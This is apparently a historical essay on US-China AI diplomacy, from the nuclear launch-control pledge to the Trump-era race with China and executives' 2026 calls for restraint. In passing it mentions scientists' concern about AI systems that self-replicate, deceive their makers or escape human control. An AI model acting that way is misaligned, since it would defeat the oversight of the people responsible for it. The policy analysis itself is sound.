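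The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify such promises, but thought they could still help, because a country that trusted its rivals not to automate their nuclear forces would have less reason to automate its own. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too, so even a little reassurance is useful. The commissioners called it "a classic prisoner's dilemma", but that is a harder problem, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does and an unverified promise is worth little. They noted in a footnote that leaders who trust machines more than people to carry out launch orders might automate anyway.

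Schmidt's commission passes the first three tests of influence. It reported to the president and Congress, and recommended seeking this commitment from China more than three years before Lima. One commissioner, Jason Matheny, joined Biden's White House staff in 2021 to work on technology and national security. The October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop", as the commissioners had wanted.

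It is harder to show that the promise depended on Schmidt. His commission asked the government to "affirm existing U.S. policy". The Arms Control Association (2023), a Washington advocacy group, says it organised a consultation with the commission in 2020, where the association's senior fellow Michael Klare urged human control over all decisions involving nuclear weapons. It says the commission adopted this advice and then influenced the 2022 review. The association has an interest in claiming success, but other specialists had similar ideas. In January 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed that states might agree to strict human control of nuclear launches, and Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office for emerging-technology policy. Schmidt's commission probably gave the specialists' proposal more authority and a wider audience, but did not invent it.

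### Officials adopt the proposal

By early 2023 the State Department was trying to turn the policy into an international norm. In The Hague that February, Under Secretary Bonnie Jenkins presented 12 non-binding norms for military AI, including human control of any nuclear launch, according to the Financial Times' *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*. These norms were the first version of the department's political declaration on military AI, and the revised version that November left out the nuclear clause.

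On 2 June 2023, Sullivan told the Arms Control Association's annual meeting that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council might agree on measures including a "human-in-the-loop" rule, notice of missile launches and better crisis communications (Sullivan 2023, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*). Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* described the "human-in-the-loop" idea as a global accord that AI could never authorise nuclear use without a person in the decision loop.

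The wording also suggests that officials had more influence than the commission. The commissioners had written about who may "authorize" nuclear weapons, whereas Biden and Xi used the words "maintain human control", which are in the 2022 statement by the three governments. This suggests that the negotiators started from that statement, but it does not prove who had the idea, because diplomats often copy from earlier documents.

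### Kissinger in Beijing

Kissinger had doubted that arms control for AI was possible. In 2019 he said that countries would develop AI weapons in secret because "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons", according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019). In 2021 he published a book on AI with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. He had been one of the four former officials who called for a world without nuclear weapons in 2007.

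In July 2023, aged 100, Kissinger travelled to Beijing as a private citizen and met Xi and the defence minister, Li Shangfu, who was under American sanctions. The BBC's *Xi Jinping meets Henry Kissinger as US seeks to defrost China ties* notes that Beijing had refused to let Li meet the US defense secretary a month earlier. Officials said Kissinger discussed AI, among other subjects, according to Newser's *Kissinger gets a warm welcome from Xi Jinping*, but that does not show that he proposed anything about nuclear launches.

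Beijing may also have been using Kissinger to influence Washington. Zhu Feng, a professor at Nanjing University, thought the visit showed how anxious the Chinese government was about persuading Americans, according to the San Juan Daily Star's *Frustrated by Biden, China courts old friends like Kissinger*.

That October, Kissinger and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, published *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) in *Foreign Affairs*. They argue that the United States and China, as the only two AI superpowers, have a brief chance to prevent the most dangerous uses of AI. They recall that Washington and Moscow discussed how to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists even while racing to expand their own arsenals. They reject Musk's six-month pause and Gary Marcus's global agency, which they say resemble nuclear-era proposals that failed because they asked great powers to give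 up sovereignty. But they do want an international agency like the IAEA in the long run.

As an immediate step, Kissinger and Allison asked Biden and Xi to talk privately about AI around the time of a Pacific summit in San Francisco in November. The leaders would tell each other how they saw the risks and what they were doing about them, then appoint American and Chinese scientists to advise on the next round of talks. Kissinger and Allison did not propose a pledge on nuclear launches.

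Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, about a month after the article appeared, and agreed to official talks on AI. The timing and part of the content are consistent with the article having influenced the talks, but any official preparing the summit could have suggested discussing AI. Before the meeting, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research institute, said that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI in nuclear command and control, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Kissinger may have made Xi more willing to discuss AI at all, but crediting him with the pledge itself would require evidence that he raised nuclear launches with Xi or that Xi later cited him. He died two weeks after Woodside, a year before the Lima meeting.

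### Unofficial dialogues

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Its leaders were John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. People with their backgrounds can easily pass ideas to their governments. There is some evidence that Washington was paying attention to such dialogues. In its 2021 report, Schmidt's commission noted that Chinese experts had joined several unofficial dialogues on the safety of military AI over the previous year, and took this as a possible sign that Beijing wanted official talks.

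The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which started in October 2023, are a less likely source of the pledge. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 were concerned with AI systems that might copy or improve themselves without human approval, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Their statement did not cover who should authorise a nuclear strike. Their dialogue may have made AI safety a more respectable subject in Beijing, but the presidents adopted none of the limits the scientists proposed.

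The closest match in subject is a series of roundtables that the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) organised for experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. According to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024), the organisers also consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors, which gave them a route into government. The first roundtable took place in 2022, when Washington, London and Paris were already making the commitment publicly. The experts met again in December 2024 and discussed how to make the Lima pledge work. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 and 2023 open letters, also supported this work on nuclear command, according to GCSP's *High-Level Roundtable*.

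Sullivan, the former national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that unofficial talks are valuable but no substitute for talks between governments. A former official would be inclined to think so, but he is right that experts cannot commit their governments. It is difficult to measure how much unofficial talks contributed to the 2024 pledge.

### From Woodside to Lima

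The White House had hoped for more from the Woodside meeting. Days before, the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Biden and Xi would pledge to ban AI from autonomous weapons and from nuclear command. The two governments agreed only to talk about AI, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the Chinese statement was vaguer about this than the American one. They did not set up formal discussions on nuclear command. Sullivan would continue to discuss it with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*.

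On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms-control official, called human control of nuclear weapons "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior". Eleven days later, a US spokesperson would not confirm that the subject would be a priority at US-Chinese talks in Geneva, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reports that an American official said beforehand that the talks would cover the technical risks of advanced systems and were unlikely to produce major deals.

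When the governments met on 14 May, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Four people who attended told The Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Americans arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls on advanced chips. Sullivan later wrote that the meeting produced no significant results, although both sides identified risks that needed more work.

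MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. The delegation list only partly supports this explanation. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), China also sent officials from its science, industry and internet ministries and agencies. Those officials may have lacked technical expertise, but they may also have been instructed to talk about chips.

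In July China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Sullivan met Wang and Xi in Beijing at the end of August. In September about 60 of the nearly 100 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul endorsed a text that called for human control over nuclear weapons use, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). China refused to endorse it but accepted similar language from Biden two months later.

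When a reporter in Lima asked what had changed, Sullivan said he could not speak for the Chinese. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he told another. "We had this agreement today." He wrote in 2026 that the sentence had taken more than a year to negotiate. He explained that Chinese officials were sceptical of any American proposal to reduce risks, and that because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, agreeing to it would show that China differed from Russia.

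Sullivan mentions neither Schmidt nor Kissinger in that essay. He told The Times that Xi and Wang believed some cooperation was necessary and had authorised the talks, but felt much less urgency than the Americans. In both accounts, Sullivan is recalling his own achievement. The Chinese side is largely undocumented, including whether Xi changed his mind, whether his officials had merely been waiting for a convenient moment, and whether they consulted Moscow. The official talks between Sullivan and Wang remain the best explanation for the pledge unless Chinese records show that one of the outsiders persuaded Xi.

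### Schmidt's investments and the race with China

Schmidt advised the government on an industry he was investing in. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. Other commissioners worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* adds that in August 2023 he founded White Stork, a company developing AI attack drones for Ukraine. He also funds the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that continued the commission's work. CNBC found no indication that he had broken ethics rules, and his spokesperson told the network he had complied with them.

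This conflict of interest matters most for the commission's advice on weapons and spending. The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and judged that existing Pentagon procedures could keep such weapons safe and lawful. That advice is good for a drone company, but it is hard to see how Schmidt could profit from a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches.

Critics also object to how the commission described China. The commissioners warned that without government action the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade. According to Responsible Statecraft, technology companies have used such warnings to resist regulation, and a country obsessed with speed has no time to ask whether the race itself is dangerous. The commissioners could answer that they saw dangers in the race too. They warned that the unchecked use of autonomous weapons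 could escalate a conflict by accident, and they recommended talks with Beijing for that reason. Sullivan similarly writes that intense competition makes diplomacy essential. Washington and Moscow, for example, negotiated limits on missiles while competing to build better ones.

Some of the commission's advice made cooperation harder. It recommended stricter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, to keep China at least two generations behind. The controls that Biden imposed in October 2022 had much the same aim, and Chinese officials were still complaining about them in Geneva. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* raises the same problem for Kissinger and Allison. It expresses doubt that Washington can persuade Beijing to help build a system of AI controls while enforcing other controls aimed at China. Schmidt continued to write about strategic competition in AI,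 including in a 2025 paper on deterrence.

### Why the narrow proposal succeeded

The launch pledge required neither country to give up anything it wanted. Scharre called it "a low bar to clear" (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). Before Woodside, Joe Wang, a former government official who had joined Schmidt's think tank, told Breaking Defense that any deal with China would be "low-hanging fruit" and that nuclear command was an ideal candidate. Leaders do not usually want to hand their most important decision to another person or a machine, so each side had its own reason to keep the promise, which made the lack of verification tolerable.

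In Geneva that same year, the two governments failed to make progress on the wider risks of advanced AI. Chinese officials did not share the Americans' fear of losing control of such systems, and they suspected that American talk of limits was "a trap", as Sullivan told The Times. A limit on frontier AI would have affected Chinese companies and perhaps kept them permanently behind. The promise about launch decisions, by contrast, did not affect export controls, commercial models or nearly all military uses of AI.

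Washington was also ready to make the promise. The Pentagon had already accepted the policy, diplomats had tested the wording with allies, and Biden could affirm it without legislation or Senate consent. The proposal for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA had none of these advantages. Governments would first have had to decide what its inspectors could see and which systems they could stop. Even a ban limited to military AI would be difficult because AI has so many civilian uses, and for that reason CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) describes an absolute ban as probably infeasible.

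A pledge that both sides already intend to keep may not make anyone much safer, and its main value may be as practice. Sullivan calls it significant because it showed that the two countries could manage a risk together while competing, and MacCarthy and Schonander suggest it as a model for later understandings. If so, the year it took is discouraging, since a proposal that limited what either country wanted to do would presumably take longer.

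The pledge also depended on the next president's interest in it. Sullivan said in Lima that he had received no assurances from Donald Trump's team. He told The Times that he had urged them during the transition to continue the dialogue on AI, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

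## Trump's return and the turn towards a race with China, 2025

Technology executives were closer to the president in 2025 than at any time since the extinction warnings began. A photograph in Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) shows Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, Sundar Pichai and Elon Musk at Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January. Of the four, only Musk had spent a decade warning that AI could threaten human survival, and some people who shared his fear expected him to convince Trump.

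### The hope that Musk would persuade Trump

In November 2024, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said it would "make a big difference" whether Trump listened to Musk or to people who opposed regulation. *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race* (Davies, 2024) reported his remarks from a conference in Lisbon. Tegmark called the contest between countries to build AI with human-level abilities a "suicide race", because nobody would control the winner's machine. He did not think that stopping it required a treaty. He expected the United States and China each to set safety standards for their own companies, for their own reasons, and then press their allies to do the same. Musk would only have to persuade Trump to do the American part.

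TechYes (2024) reported that David Robusto, an analyst at the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought Musk "could emerge as a champion for AI safety". Musk had co-founded OpenAI, signed the 2023 pause letter and supported the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Robusto conceded that Musk had proposed little besides a safety agency, but took this as a sign that others could still influence his thinking. A column in the Anchorage Daily News (2024) predicted that Musk would put ideology and ego before his financial interests.

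There were already reasons for doubt. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order, and Fortune (2024) reported that experts expected him to do so whatever his advisers wanted. Musk was building AI at his own company, xAI, and campaigning against what he called "woke" AI. Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) noted that these positions conflicted in practice. Anthropic was then working with the Energy Department to keep its Claude models from helping people build nuclear weapons. Musk had long warned about dangers of this kind, but stopping a model from answering questions looks much like the "censorship" he and his new allies denounced.

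### Musk's months in government

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day, as The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. Musk by then had a White House role and direct access to the president, but he was "conspicuously silent" about the repeal, according to HeraldNet's opinion column *Musk's abrupt silence on AI concerns is deafening*. On 23 January Trump signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave officials 180 days to write a plan and required them to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that hindered that policy.

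Musk had exceptional access to Trump. He had spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 election, most of it to help Trump, and regularly flew to Florida with him at weekends, Fortune reported. He used most of his influence to cut federal spending and staff through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). His interventions on AI usually concerned OpenAI. The day after Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, Musk said publicly that they did not have the money. In May he tried to block a huge OpenAI data centre in Abu Dhabi. He told the Emirati company involved that Trump would not endorse it unless xAI had a part in it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in The Independent's *Musk tried to block massive Trump-backed Mideast AI deal*. The project went ahead without xAI.

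His other companies may have benefited too. *130 Days of Elon Musk*, a report from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, lists contracts that agencies reportedly considered steering to them, including a $2.4 billion air-traffic communications contract that Verizon held. Warren, a Democrat, opposes Musk, and many of the report's items are allegations from the press.

A little evidence points the other way. xAI signed an agreement to work with the US AI Safety Institute, the testing office that Gina Raimondo had announced during the Bletchley summit. The institute's staff had feared DOGE's cuts because most of them were still on probation and easy to dismiss, but the office survived the first round. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributes this to support from Congress and industry and to the staff's technical expertise, and does not credit Musk.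 In June the Commerce Department renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Musk left DOGE at the end of May and held a joint press conference with Trump in the Oval Office. Within a week they were insulting each other online. Their dispute was over the president's budget bill, which Musk thought would add too much to the national debt, rather than AI safety. They were on better terms by the end of the year. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, writes that Musk was later "allegedly" among the executives who persuaded Trump to drop an order placing modest rules on frontier models. If that is true, Musk used his access to Trump to oppose the kind of policy he had requested in 2017.

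So Musk passed the access test more easily than anyone since the Cold War scientists, but there is no policy to apply the other three tests to. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, called the result close to the worst case for AI safety. It suggested two possible reasons for Musk's disengagement, that people had overrated his influence or that DOGE kept him busy. His interest in xAI is another possibility. Tegmark's plan had depended on what Musk would choose to ask for.

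### Vance in Paris

The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February. France had already shifted the focus from safety to "action", mainly meaning investment and wider use of AI. Vice President JD Vance went further, telling the other leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that restrictions would paralyse a promising technology and unfairly benefit "incumbents". Critics had made the same regulatory capture argument against Altman in 2023, and Vance now used it to explain why the United States would not regulate. In the speech's best-known line, quoted in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, he said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

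Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that China's signature surprised some observers, and that Vance, without naming Beijing, warned other governments against cheap technology from "authoritarian" states.

The American refusal to sign the summit statement is weaker evidence of hostility to safety than the speech, because the statement was mainly about access to AI, jobs and the environment. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity and climate. The Future of Life Institute also urged countries not to sign, because it found the text vague and unambitious, and Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".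 Washington therefore did what the institute had asked, but for nearly opposite reasons, which the list of signatories alone would not show.

### Sacks and the AI Action Plan

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host, had far more effect on the administration's AI policy than Musk. He held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in 2024 and became the president's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency. The January order made that adviser one of three officials responsible for the new plan. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sacks produced the plan with Sriram Krishnan, formerly of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They launched it on 23 July at a live podcast in Washington, where the guests included Vance and the chief executives of the chip companies Nvidia and AMD. Sacks told the audience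 that losing the race would have "unthinkable" consequences.

The 28-page plan makes more than 90 recommendations, including loosening federal and state rules, building data centres and power supplies, exporting American AI to approved countries and limiting China's access to it. The section on diplomacy treats international bodies mainly as places to counter Chinese influence, and says many of them have promoted burdensome regulation. It does not propose any agreement with China on limiting AI. The plan does, however, acknowledge that developers poorly understand how their most advanced systems work. It recommends research on controlling these systems and directs the renamed testing office to examine frontier models for risks such as help with making weapons.

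Sacks had a job in government, his plan carried his views, and he wrote it before the policies that followed. The only doubt about his influence is whether those policies would have been different without him. Trump said on a podcast in June 2024, before he appointed Sacks, that the United States had to "take the lead over China" in AI. Another adviser would probably have received the same instruction, but might have viewed safety advocates differently. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

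Companies made their own requests for the plan. In March OpenAI asked the government to let it train models on copyrighted material without restriction, protect it from state laws and tighten export controls on Chinese competitors, according to GZERO Media's *Inside the fight to shape Trump's AI policy*. The plan did not mention copyright, although Trump supported the companies' position in his speech that day. It told agencies to consider withholding AI funds from states with burdensome rules, which offered less protection than OpenAI wanted. It also promised stricter enforcement of chip controls, but a week earlier the administration had said it would let Nvidia resume sales of one of its AI chips to China, a decision that Amodei and others opposed. The companies may have influenced such details, but they could not have set the plan's aim, because seven weeks before the deadline for submissions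 Trump had already ordered officials to pursue dominance.

### Sam Altman's change of position

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing that its chairman, Ted Cruz, had called "Winning the AI Race". Two years earlier Altman had told another committee that the government should create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models. When Cruz asked him about requiring prior government approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

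In 2023 he had also wanted official safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself. Now, when a senator asked whether the government's standards institute should set standards, he said they could be helpful but he did not think they were needed. He did not repeat his request for independent audits, and he proposed no international body, though in 2023 he had suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He made one new request, for a single "light touch" federal framework, saying he could not imagine how a company would comply with 50 sets of state rules.

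Altman explained the change partly by saying that America's lead over China was small and could be lost if approvals were slow. He still said that self-regulation was not enough and that some policy was good, but he had become more afraid of rules going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works". These views are consistent, because a licensing system can be a good idea in theory and still work badly once officials run it.

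Others saw commercial motives. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model that anyone could download. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that OpenAI's warnings about Chinese models were a "competitive play". Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said the company was using national security to advance its commercial goals. OpenAI also needed permits and electricity for Stargate, which Altman had announced at the White House beside Trump. It is unclear from his testimony which motive mattered most.

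Altman was following policy more than leading it. Trump had made AI dominance the official goal in January and Vance had attacked AI regulation in February, so when Altman asked for light-touch regulation in May, the administration already supported it.

### Deterrence in place of a treaty

In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that tries to obtain restraint from rival governments without any agreement between them. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, and Wang then led Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models. They call their main idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

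1. A state that built superintelligence first might use it to dominate the others, or might lose control of it. Either would threaten its rivals' survival.
2. Rivals would therefore try to stop any state that seemed close to succeeding.
3. They could do so fairly easily, because the largest training runs depend on big data centres that are hard to hide or defend. A rival could start with spying, move on to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and finally bomb the buildings.
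4. A government that expects this has little to gain from racing ahead, so it holds back.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this situation already exists to some degree and that governments should make it more stable. It suggests telling rivals in advance what would provoke which response, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. It also calls on states to track advanced chips and protect finished models from theft, to keep both from terrorists. It argues that a moratorium would probably not hold without verification, since each side would suspect the other of cheating. It also opposes a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, which China would notice and might attack.

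Sabotage does not depend on agreed inspections, but a government would still have to find out what a foreign data centre was training. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage would have to come before a rival reached a threshold that experts cannot define, so a leader might strike because of a false alarm. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* treats such attacks as one of the worst dangers of the race. It warns that uncertainty about who is ahead could lead either country to attack data centres, or Beijing to move against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. Defenders of deterrence by sabotage can answer that the temptation to attack will exist whether or not anyone writes about it, and that clear warnings at least reduce the chance of a mistake.

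The paper had influential authors, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had worked for Wang at Scale AI. Like the paper, the Action Plan recommends better tracking of chips and stronger security against theft. But the US government had restricted chip exports since 2022, and many specialists had already suggested ways to track chips. The plan does not include the paper's distinctive idea, a declared threat to sabotage a rival's AI project.

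### Appeals from outside the administration

People without such access took their proposals to the public and the United Nations. On 22 September Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the opening of the General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders. More than 200 people had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used to do, and on ways to enforce those limits. The organisers offered examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission, but left governments to decide the list.

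Kratsios gave Washington's answer two days later, telling the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A treaty between governments would not necessarily create such control, but he proposed no alternative limits. The organisers had access to the UN's audience and to some foreign governments, but the United States did not move towards their position.

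Trump himself told the General Assembly on 23 September that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets. Trump's call for verification was therefore a real change in the American position, although he did not explain how the system would work or what data states would have to provide.

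Trump's proposal was probably not a response to the call for red lines the day before. The signatories wanted limits on AI, whereas Trump wanted to use AI to enforce limits on biological weapons, and one day is very little time to add a new policy to a presidential speech. Trump introduced the idea by blaming "reckless experiments overseas" for the Covid pandemic, and he had signed an order on such experiments in May. Amodei and others had warned for years that AI could help people make pathogens, which may have made officials more interested in biosecurity, but Trump's own concern about the experiments was enough to explain the proposal.

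The Future of Life Institute published its next appeal on 22 October. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". They included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Tegmark had spent 2024 hoping for one ally close to Trump, and the institute now had several who could speak to Trump's voters.

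The coalition was broader than in 2023 but lacked the heads of the leading AI companies. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis had all signed the sentence about extinction, but none signed the new statement, which called for a prohibition that would have stopped part of their companies' work. The statement did not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how anyone would verify it in China, and scientists might find it hard to agree that a system is safe before anyone has built it. It could succeed as a statement of principle without those details, but a government that agreed with it would still have had to design the policy.

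Bannon's signature gave the statement a way to reach Trump's supporters, but there is no evidence that it changed the president's decisions that year. Trump met Xi in South Korea eight days after the statement appeared, and they announced no limits on AI. Officials became more interested in safety in 2026 because of a new frontier model, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The model explains that change more directly than a petition from the previous autumn does.

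### Who persuaded Washington that it was in a race?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that people with business motives have promoted the idea of an AI arms race since the mid-2010s, mainly to resist regulation. They used it against a federal privacy law, antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. More recently, the institute says, companies have also used it to obtain subsidies and official support. The argument that oversight would help China is powerful, and by 2025 some of the people who had made it were in government. Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the data company Palantir, had co-founded an annual forum where investors and legislators discussed the Chinese threat, and Trump nominated him for a senior post at the State Department.

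Executives also changed their message. In 2017, Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to The Cairo Review. By 2025 he wanted democracies to stay ahead, much as Schmidt's commission had in 2021.

But officials had their own reasons to believe in the race. Biden's first controls on chip exports came a month before ChatGPT appeared. The Cairo Review traces them to Jake Sullivan, to former staff of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who had joined the government, and to a belief in Washington that control over a few key technologies could slow China down. AI Now also accepts that core parts of the policy began under Biden. The controls closed a large market to Nvidia and other American chip companies, which complained bitterly. The industry is unlikely to have chosen that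 policy if it had invented the race for profit.

People worried about existential risk also contributed to the controls. From about 2018, researchers who wanted to keep AI safe, including Jack Clark before he co-founded Anthropic, had argued that restricting computing power was a good way to govern AI, because chips are easier to count and restrict than software. Open Philanthropy, which funded RAND's work on Biden's executive order, was also a major donor to the Georgetown centre. The Cairo Review argues that officials then used a method meant to prevent misuse by anyone against China in particular, and that this has blocked an international system for AI safety. The second claim is too strong, since Beijing later signed the Bletchley Declaration and accepted Biden's nuclear pledge. The controls did, however, hamper the Geneva talks.

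The official explanation fits the evidence better for export controls, and the industry explanation fits it better for deregulation. Sullivan wanted to slow China, but he also wanted talks with Beijing and reporting rules for American companies. Trump's advisers continued the competition with China and dropped most of the rest, as many investors had wanted. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 gave both groups a new reason to believe that the US was in a race with China. Cole McFaul, an analyst at the Georgetown centre, told GZERO Media that he considered American leadership in AI a matter of national security, but worried that some of Washington's most influential advisers on it were "also those with the most to gain".

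## The executives' calls for a slowdown in 2026

The heads of the leading American AI companies mostly asked the US government to help them compete in 2025, but in 2026 several asked for restraints on their own companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic changed his requests the most. In January he wanted Congress to make companies disclose their safety practices, and by the end of November he wanted the government to have the power to halt work on a model. Throughout the year he also pressed for tighter limits on chip sales to China, although his most ambitious proposal needed China's agreement.

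### Chip controls and the January essay

Amodei campaigned for export controls before he called for a slowdown. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its model, he wrote that Chinese companies would need millions of advanced chips to match the AI he expected by 2026 or 2027. Without the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He added that AI might then help build better AI, turning a temporary lead into a lasting one.

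He had little success with Trump, who let Nvidia resume some sales to China that summer and allowed sales of a more powerful chip in December. At the World Economic Forum in Davos the next month, Amodei compared the policy to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

On 26 January 2026 Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", Axios reported. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the remedies more worth reading than the warnings. Amodei called it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because other companies and authoritarian governments would carry on. He saw room only for a slight moderation in the pace of development, and argued that if democracies denied their rivals chips, they could use the time they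 gained to build more carefully.

### A postponed order and the June essay

In May, technology investors with access to Trump persuaded him to postpone an executive order on AI. He might have hesitated without them, since removing barriers to AI had been his policy from the start, and he had still signed an order by 10 June. Amodei immediately asked for more, including compulsory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This was harder to obtain than the delay, which needed only Trump's agreement, because Congress would have to pass a law.

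Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he and other safety advocates had asked for transparency because nothing more seemed possible. He now thought the danger had been proved by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he said had upended cybersecurity. He proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an unsafe aircraft. Outside experts would test whether each powerful model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research in ways that worsened the other dangers. The government could then block or reverse the model's release.

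Anthropic published a framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months.

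Amodei did not yet ask for a slowdown. He wrote that governments might need stronger measures if AI became more like nuclear material than aircraft, but that they should not go further than the emerging dangers warranted.

In June he proposed a foreign policy closer to an alliance than to arms control. Democracies would share chips, deny them to adversaries, and defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences. Other countries could join later if they accepted the coalition's standards, which included rejecting AI-powered repression. He proposed no international limit on autonomous weapons. He wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and place legal checks on those who command them, but he considered the weapons a legitimate defence against foreign enemies.

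Several policy specialists commented on drafts of the essay, including Jason Matheny, who had served on Schmidt's commission and in Biden's White House, and Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the study of the Baruch Plan. Amodei's proposal was more detailed than Musk's 2017 appeal to the governors, which called for a regulator but said little about its rules.

At a lunch during the Group of Seven summit in Évian, France, he also asked Trump in person to lead a coalition of democracies. The request achieved no more than Bohr's appeal to Roosevelt had, and Trump's main AI diplomacy that autumn was with Xi. In July, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put forward further plans.

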